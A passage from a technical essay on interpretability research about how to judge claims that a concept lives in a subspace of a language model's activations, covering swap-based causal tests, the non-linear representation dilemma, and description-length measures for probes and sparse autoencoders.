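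The full space scores near the bottom, so requiring isolation excludes it without any limit on dimension. The best-scoring method used subspaces with about 4% of the dimensions, or around 164. When Huang and colleagues varied the size from about 1% to 50% of the available dimensions, larger subspaces generally scored higher on cause and lower on isolation. Naowarat and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off with classifiers, but here it appears in the model's own answers.

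If a model answers every prompt correctly, swapping a zero-dimensional subspace changes no answers, so the cause score is 0, the isolation score is 100 and the average is 50. That average would be higher than the full space's. Averages around 50 are therefore hard to interpret without the two separate scores, and a good subspace needs both to be high.

Ordinary distributed alignment search trains a subspace only to change the target attribute. Whichever city attribute it targeted, swapping the subspace it found also changed the continent and the time zone. Training the subspace to leave other attributes unchanged as well (isolation) raised the average score by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 on new prompts. Isolation also varied by layer. For the country attribute, it rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a model may separate attributes only gradually.

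Some pairs of concepts were hard to separate with every supervised method, especially country and language, and latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues had used latitude and longitude as their example of two separate features because they regarded the values as independent. Two concepts can vary independently in the world even when we can't change one in a model without changing the other, and this seems to be the case for latitude and longitude.

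But the right subspace can still get a low isolation score. If changing it makes a model treat Paris as a Japanese city, the model's answer for the language spoken there may reasonably change to Japanese too, even if the two facts are stored separately. Huang and colleagues compare such changes to ripple effects. A high score can also mislead, because isolation is tested only on the listed attributes. A subspace could score perfectly while also containing a city's population, if population isn't on the list.

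Later benchmarks use similar tests. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of evaluations for sparse autoencoders, averages the same cause and isolation scores. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods for finding the variables of a hypothesised algorithm inside a language model. Distributed alignment search consistently did best. Autoencoder features did worse than every method except replacing the full vector, and neither they nor principal components generally improved on selecting individual units.

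*MIB* attributes the lead of distributed alignment search partly to its training, since it was the only method compared that learned its features from the hypothesised algorithm. The result therefore doesn't show that models divide their activations into such subspaces. The methods also found only weak evidence of a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition, so the tests can still give a negative result for a concept that seems natural to a person.

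### What stays outside the subspace

A swap can succeed even if the rest of the activation also holds the concept, as long as later layers follow the part that changed. Guerner and colleagues require more in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*. They also want the complement, meaning everything at right angles to the subspace, to contain no information about the concept. If C is the concept and x⊥ is the part of the activation in the complement, the requirement is

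I(C; x⊥) = 0,

where I is mutual information under their artificial distribution, which removes accidental correlations between the two parts.

The full space always meets this requirement, because nothing lies outside it. Guerner and colleagues exclude it by limiting subspaces to K − 1 dimensions. Isolation would also exclude the full space, because it penalises subspaces that contain other concepts.

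A subspace can also fail because of information that the network never uses. Suppose singular verbs are at (1, 1) and plural verbs at (−1, −1), and later layers use only the first coordinate. Swapping the first coordinate changes the output from plural to singular, so the first axis passes the causal test. It fails the test on the complement because the second coordinate also encodes grammatical number. The diagonal line through (1, 1) and (−1, −1) passes both tests, even though the second coordinate has no effect on the output. Erasure methods such as LEACE also have to remove the diagonal line, since a probe can use either coordinate.

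A causal test on the complement would leave the subspace alone and swap everything else. If the subspace contains all the information about grammatical number that the model uses, the output verb should keep its number. The first axis passes this test because the model doesn't use the second coordinate. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes distributed alignment search as setting aside a leftover subspace for activity that makes no difference to the behaviour under study. Swapping the leftover subspace would show whether it affects that behaviour.

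If later layers add the two coordinates instead, swapping only the first gives (1, −1), which sums to zero and favours neither form. An ordinary swap therefore has less effect when the model also uses a backup copy. Engels and colleagues averaged the rest of the activation, which kept such copies from interfering but also meant they could not measure them. Researchers would have to restore the original contents and repeat the edit before claiming that the weekday makes no difference outside its plane.

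### A line that works when the plane around it does not

A swap can also change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose part of an activation has two coordinates, with English texts at (−1, 0) and French texts at (1, 0). Only the second coordinate affects later layers, which would produce French if it rose to 1. But it stays at 0 for both languages, and the model normally chooses its output language by another route.

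Now suppose a search for the "French" direction settles on the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The component along this diagonal is −0.71 for the English activation and 0.71 for the French one. Copying the French value into the English run adds 1.41 times the diagonal, or (1, 1), so the activation becomes (0, 1) and the output switches to French. Yet swapping the two coordinates, separately or together, doesn't change the output, because later layers don't use the first coordinate and the second is the same in both runs.

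So a swap can succeed on a line and fail on a plane that contains the line. The containment claim, by contrast, stays true whenever the subspace grows. For interventions, a subspace's size alone doesn't show whether it is safe to use or genuinely represents the concept.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) warned about this effect in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* and called it an "interpretability illusion". Geiger, the lead author of distributed alignment search, co-wrote both that paper and a 2024 reply led by Wu. In the reply, Wu and colleagues objected that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it would include some explanations that researchers have good reason to accept. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces.

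A subspace can include an ignored component without being misleading. In the verb example, the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) includes a coordinate that later layers never read, but a swap along it produces (1, 1), where real singular verbs are. In the French example, the swap produces (0, 1), which no English or French text produces. A reasonable test is therefore whether the edited activation resembles one the model produces for some real input. Copying values from a real run doesn't guarantee this resemblance, because the copied part may never occur together with the part that remains.

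Another check is to compare the edit with a swap of the whole activation. In the French example, editing the line has a large effect and swapping the whole activation has none, which should make a researcher suspicious of the edit. The weekday circle does better on this test, because swapping the whole activation had a slightly larger effect than editing the circle. The day's activation therefore influenced the answer by the model's ordinary route, although some of the effect of editing the circle could still have come through another route.

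### Non-linear maps that match any algorithm

All these searches use a rotation, which can pick out only linear subspaces. If a concept follows a curved or tangled pattern, it seems natural to replace the rotation with a more flexible map φ: apply φ to the activation, swap some coordinates, and apply the inverse of φ. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, the method can match a network to any algorithm for its task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

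1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
4. The network has room to arrange the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for most networks. They show that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random initial weights, if the numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that real language models can still produce all their outputs.

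In outline, φ can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so φ can send that activation to a point whose coordinates list the algorithm's variables for that input. A swap then combines coordinates from two inputs. If no real input has that combination, the inverse of φ can send it to any activation that gives the predicted answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The proof covers swaps whose values come from actual inputs, the kind distributed alignment search uses in practice.

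The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They repeated Geiger and colleagues' object-matching experiment with invertible neural networks in place of rotations. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply by the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored the comparisons. With the non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex maps reached more than 80% accuracy when they swapped eight of the 16 dimensions for each comparison.

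Another hypothesis, that the network copies the first object and makes all the comparisons later, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The theorem implies that a suitable map should exist, and further experiments suggested that the learned maps were too small to match it.

They then studied the Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm stores whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and then picks the name that should receive the object. Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, while those with 31 and 70 million did not. Non-linear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

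In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, the accuracy of rotations roughly followed the model's own and came close to perfect only after full training, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis for this task, but that they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. They also caution that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so a rotation, like the non-linear map, may supply part of the solution.

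Unlimited linear dimension causes a different failure. A full linear swap has k = d and leaves nothing to learn. It makes the base run give the network's answer for the source, so it can't make a random network solve a task, and it fails when the test requires another concept to stay the same. With an unrestricted φ, the swap can be limited to some of the coordinates. Requiring isolation doesn't prevent the failure in this case, because the theorem applies to any algorithm, including one that stores a city's country and language as separate variables.

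Unlike a test of isolation, a test on new inputs can't rule out a full swap, which works just as well on names the researcher has never tried because it only copies an activation. But it can expose a non-linear map that has only memorized its training names. The non-linear maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but when Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, accuracy on the test names was low, as we would expect from a lookup table. A claim about a non-linear subspace therefore needs a test on unfamiliar inputs as well as a test of isolation.

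Researchers have reason to keep trying non-linear maps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, methods that used non-linear functions in training were substantially better at locating an algorithm's variables. Models may store some variables in ways that no rotation can separate, or the maps may do some of the computation themselves. Running the same methods on models with random weights would help distinguish these explanations, because a high score on such a model can only come from the map.

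## Compactness measured by description length

A plane in activation space and a lookup table may recover the weekday equally well, but the plane has a much shorter description. Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one that lets someone send the data in the fewest bits, counting both the explanation and whatever it fails to predict. By this standard, a subspace claim has content if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it takes to state the claim. The subspace can have any number of dimensions, as long as each extra dimension saves more bits than it takes to describe.

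### The cost of naming a subspace

We can name a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space by listing k vectors that span it, which takes kd numbers. But many lists name the same subspace, because we can replace the k vectors with any k independent mixtures of them. Choosing the mixtures takes k² numbers that make no difference to the subspace, which leaves kd − k² = k(d − k). For a model with 4,096 dimensions, such as Llama 3.1 8B, the counts are:

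| Dimension of the subspace | Numbers needed to name it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,095 |
| 2 | 8,188 |
| 2,048 | 4,194,304 |
| 4,094 | 8,188 |
| 4,096 | 0 |

The count falls again after the halfway point because we can specify a 4,094-dimensional subspace by specifying the plane at right angles to it. The full space needs no description, so by this count alone it would be the best claim. We therefore have to add the length of the readout's description inside the subspace.

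A linear readout for the weekday needs six scores, each with an offset and one weight per dimension. In the full 4,096-dimensional space, that takes 6 × 4,097 = 24,582 numbers. In a plane, the readout takes 6 × 3 = 18 numbers and specifying the plane takes 8,188, for a total of 8,206. Specifying a six-dimensional subspace takes 24,540 numbers and its readout takes 42, which again totals 24,582. This matches the total for the full space because six independent rows of weights already determine a six-dimensional subspace. A researcher who claims only "the full space" therefore still has to specify the smaller subspace through the readout's weights.

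These counts become lengths in bits once we fix the precision of each number. Without a fixed precision, a single number with unlimited digits could encode a whole table. Suppose each of 50,000 texts is about one day of the week, and all seven days are equally common. Sending the days directly takes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits per text, or about 140,000 bits in total. At eight bits per number, the plane and its readout take about 66,000 bits, and if the readout is always right, nothing more needs to be sent. The readout from the full space takes about 197,000 bits, which is more than sending the days directly.

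A lookup table that gives the day for each text is just that list, so it doesn't shorten the description. The containment claim is still true of the full space, but that no longer counts in its favour. The non-linear maps that can match a network to any algorithm would also need a longer description for every entry they memorise.

### Sending labels with a probe

Eight bits for every weight is a crude price, since many weights hardly matter. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed two better ways to measure the cost of a probe. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and wants to send them to Bob. Their online code works as follows:

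1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, starting weights and training method.
2. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
3. Both train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so one predicted at 90% costs 0.15 bits and one predicted at 1% costs 6.6.
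4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the total each time, until Bob has all the labels.

Alice never sends the probe's weights, but if the probe needs many examples, the early blocks take more bits to send. The second method, a variational code, includes the weights in the description length and uses fewer bits for a weight whose exact value makes little difference.

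Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, using part-of-speech tags and the random tags of Hewitt and Liang's control task. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Without a probe, either set of tags would take about 5,100 kilobits to encode.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
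| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but those tags took 75% more bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave the real tags a shorter code. Code length also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. In a second experiment on parts of speech, replacing ELMo's trained layers with random ones lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but lengthened the online code from 192 to 294 kilobits.

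The variational code also removes units that take more bits to describe than they save in encoding the tags. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's first hidden layer shrank from 1,000 units to 55 for the real tags and 272 for the random ones. With fewer units, the probe could depend on fewer directions of activation space, so counting the bits needed to describe the weights limited the readout's dimension without a preset cap.

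Like high selectivity, a short code can come from a confound, such as the format of the reasoning problems.

### Usable information and accuracy-complexity curves

Instead of charging for a readout, we can restrict which readouts count. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information that X gives about Y for a chosen class V of predictors:

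I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y | X) is the average number of bits per label under the best predictor in V that sees X, and H_V(Y) is the same average for the best predictor in V that doesn't. In one of their examples, an encrypted message has high mutual information with the plans it describes but is useless to an opponent without the computing power to decrypt it.

If V contains every function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, which is all the containment claim requires. The two can differ when V contains only linear readouts. In the exclusive-or example, the two coordinates carry one bit about whether they differ, but a linear readout can use none of it because both classes have the same average. Once the network stores the product as a third coordinate, a linear readout can use the whole bit. Processing can never increase mutual information, but as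 *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, it can increase usable information by making existing information easier to use.

But usable information gives no reason to prefer a plane to the full space, because it never falls as the subspace grows.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, measure a probe's accuracy and complexity separately. They call a probe Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a curve, and the area under it gives a single score for a representation. On such a curve, a plane that predicts the weekday as well as the full space does would be the better choice.

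The area is finite only if the researcher sets a maximum complexity, and that choice can change the result. Suppose a readout from layer A is 90% accurate at every rank, while one from layer B is 80% accurate up to rank 5 and 99% accurate at higher ranks. Over ranks 1 to 10, layer A has the higher average accuracy (90% against 89.5%), but over ranks 1 to 20, layer B does (94.3% against 90%).

### A circle as one angle or many directions

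So far the data have been labels for one concept. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the same principle to whole activations. They treat a sparse autoencoder as a code in which Alice sends the active features for each token and Bob uses the dictionary to rebuild the activation. If L₀ features are active out of D, and each activity takes B bits, the length per token is at most about

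L₀ × (B + log₂ D),

where log₂ D is the cost of naming a feature. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active features out of 25,000 and B = 7, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 coordinates at the same precision takes 5,376.

That second figure is the description length when the full space is treated as a single feature. The equation x = I·x still holds for every activation, but the description is nearly four times as long as the autoencoder's. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat uneven, because the autoencoder recovers only 93% of the variance.

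They also consider the opposite extreme, a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. They give its description length as 13,993 bits, which is the product of the 1,999 bits for the name and the 7 bits for the activity. Their formula adds the two, giving about 2,006 bits. The autoencoder's description is still shorter, but by much less.

The same formula lets us compare ways of coding a circle. Suppose GPT-2 small had 1,024 circular features, and we wanted each angle to the nearest of 128 steps and each strength to 7 bits:

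| Dictionary | Bits each time a circle is active | Numbers in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| One plane per circle | 10 + 7 + 7 = 24 | 1.6 million |
| 128 directions per circle, one active | 17 + 7 = 24 | 100.7 million |
| 8 directions per circle, two active | 2 × (13 + 7) = 40 | 6.3 million |

The first two tie because picking one of 128 directions takes as many bits as specifying one of 128 angles, but the plane's dictionary is 64 times smaller. Ayonrinde and colleagues don't count the dictionary's length because Alice sends it only once. At eight bits per number, the extra 99 million numbers would add less than one bit per use over a billion uses, but almost 800 bits per use over a million.

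Real autoencoders tend to be closer to the third row. An autoencoder can capture a manifold with a few directions that span its subspace, or tile it with many directions that each cover a small region. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) find that trained autoencoders mix the two, which they call dilution.

Tiling a feature with directions becomes harder as the feature's dimension grows. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) considers a feature that fills a region of an m-dimensional subspace when only k < m directions may be active at once. It proves that reaching error ε takes at least a constant times (t/ε)^((m − k)/k) directions, where t is the length of the feature's vectors. With one active direction, halving the error doubles this bound for a plane and multiplies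 it by 32 for a six-dimensional feature. If m directions may be active together, m directions are enough in total.

Training for sparsity alone encourages tiling, as Engels and colleagues found with their artificial circle, because it doesn't penalize a larger dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) warns that an autoencoder may tile common manifolds instead of learning rarer features. The log₂ D term in the formula discourages tiling because it grows with the dictionary. When Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders with equal error on images of handwritten digits, the one with the shortest description used features that resembled pen strokes. The sparser autoencoders had features that looked like whole digits, and the denser ones had features that looked like small fragments.

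Description length can also indicate when to merge two concepts. Suppose two yes-or-no features are each active on 10% of inputs, independently. Coding them separately takes 0.94 bits per input, slightly less than the 0.95 bits needed to code "only the first", "only the second" and "both" as three features. Sparsity alone would favour the three features, because fewer are active on average. If the two original features occurred together on 9% of inputs, the three features would take only 0.60 bits, and adding a feature for "both" would be worthwhile.

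### Dictionaries whose units are subspaces

Several groups have built autoencoders in which each unit is a subspace. For each activation, the encoder picks a few blocks of directions and may use every direction within a chosen block. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, first tested three such designs on artificial sums of known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. The blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

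They then applied the three designs to DINOv3, an image model from Meta. Reconstruction error alone favoured large blocks, so they used description length to choose the block size. All three designs described the activations in fewer bits than autoencoders built from single directions, and the concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions. This is good evidence that penalizing complexity can favour small subspaces over both single directions and very large blocks, at least in one image model.

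Dalili and Mahdavi worked with GPT-2 small. Their dictionary had 4,096 blocks of six directions, with 20 blocks active per token. They compared it with ordinary autoencoders that had the same 24,576 directions and the same 120 active numbers:

| Measure on GPT-2 small | Blocks | Best ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which member of a family (such as which weekday) a text mentions | 86.2% | 68.9% |
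| Absorption, the share of a family's representation that its main units miss | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Model's predictive performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| How well a written explanation predicts when a unit is active | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Dalili and Mahdavi don't report lengths in bits for this comparison, but the formula gives an estimate. The ordinary autoencoders need 120 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 2,590 bits per token. The blocks need 1,200, from 20 names of 12 bits each and 120 coordinates of 8 bits each (one extra for the sign). Some of this saving comes from reconstructing less accurately, so a fair test would first match the errors.

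A block can also hold more than one concept. One of the six-dimensional blocks in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied separate regions within it. The block's size therefore doesn't give the dimension of the weekday feature.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) uses units that respond to squares of projections. If weekdays lie on a circle in the plane of two perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂, the unit (v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)² has the same value at every angle, so one unit of rank two can detect that some weekday is present.

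Three versions were trained on a small Qwen 3.5 language model, with units limited to one direction, limited to a few directions, or unrestricted. Units with a few directions reconstructed activations better than units with one, and unrestricted units did better still. But most of the unrestricted units became full-rank, using the whole space, while five dimensions captured most of the restricted ones well.

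### The choice of code

The main objection to description length is that it depends on the code. A researcher can give a favourite subspace a short description by assigning it a one-bit name. Even without this trick, the researcher has to choose the precision of each number, the error to tolerate and the amount of data. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis et al., 2026) divides an explanation's length into an objective structural part and a subjective part for relating the components to human concepts. It also defines faithfulness relative to an error measure that the interpreter chooses.

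There is no agreed rate for trading complexity against accuracy, such as a number of bits per point of accuracy. Different codes can also give different description lengths for the same probe. Voita and Titov got similar results from their two codes, but they note that earlier work on images found variational codes to be much longer than online ones.

The best reply is to compare the rival descriptions under one fixed code, which doesn't require a universal exchange rate. Lee and colleagues already ask researchers to fix the model, location, feature and data before testing a claim about linear representation. If researchers also fix the precision and the error, the claim that a plane gives a shorter description than the full space or seven separate directions is definite and could be false.

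They can then vary the code to see whether the ranking holds. In the GPT-2 example, the sparse autoencoder beats the raw activations at any precision above about 1.4 bits per number, so that result hardly depends on the precision chosen. Its lead over the dictionary of whole texts disappears at about 16 bits. But that dictionary would need about 10^602 vectors, and any code that included them in the description length would rule it out.
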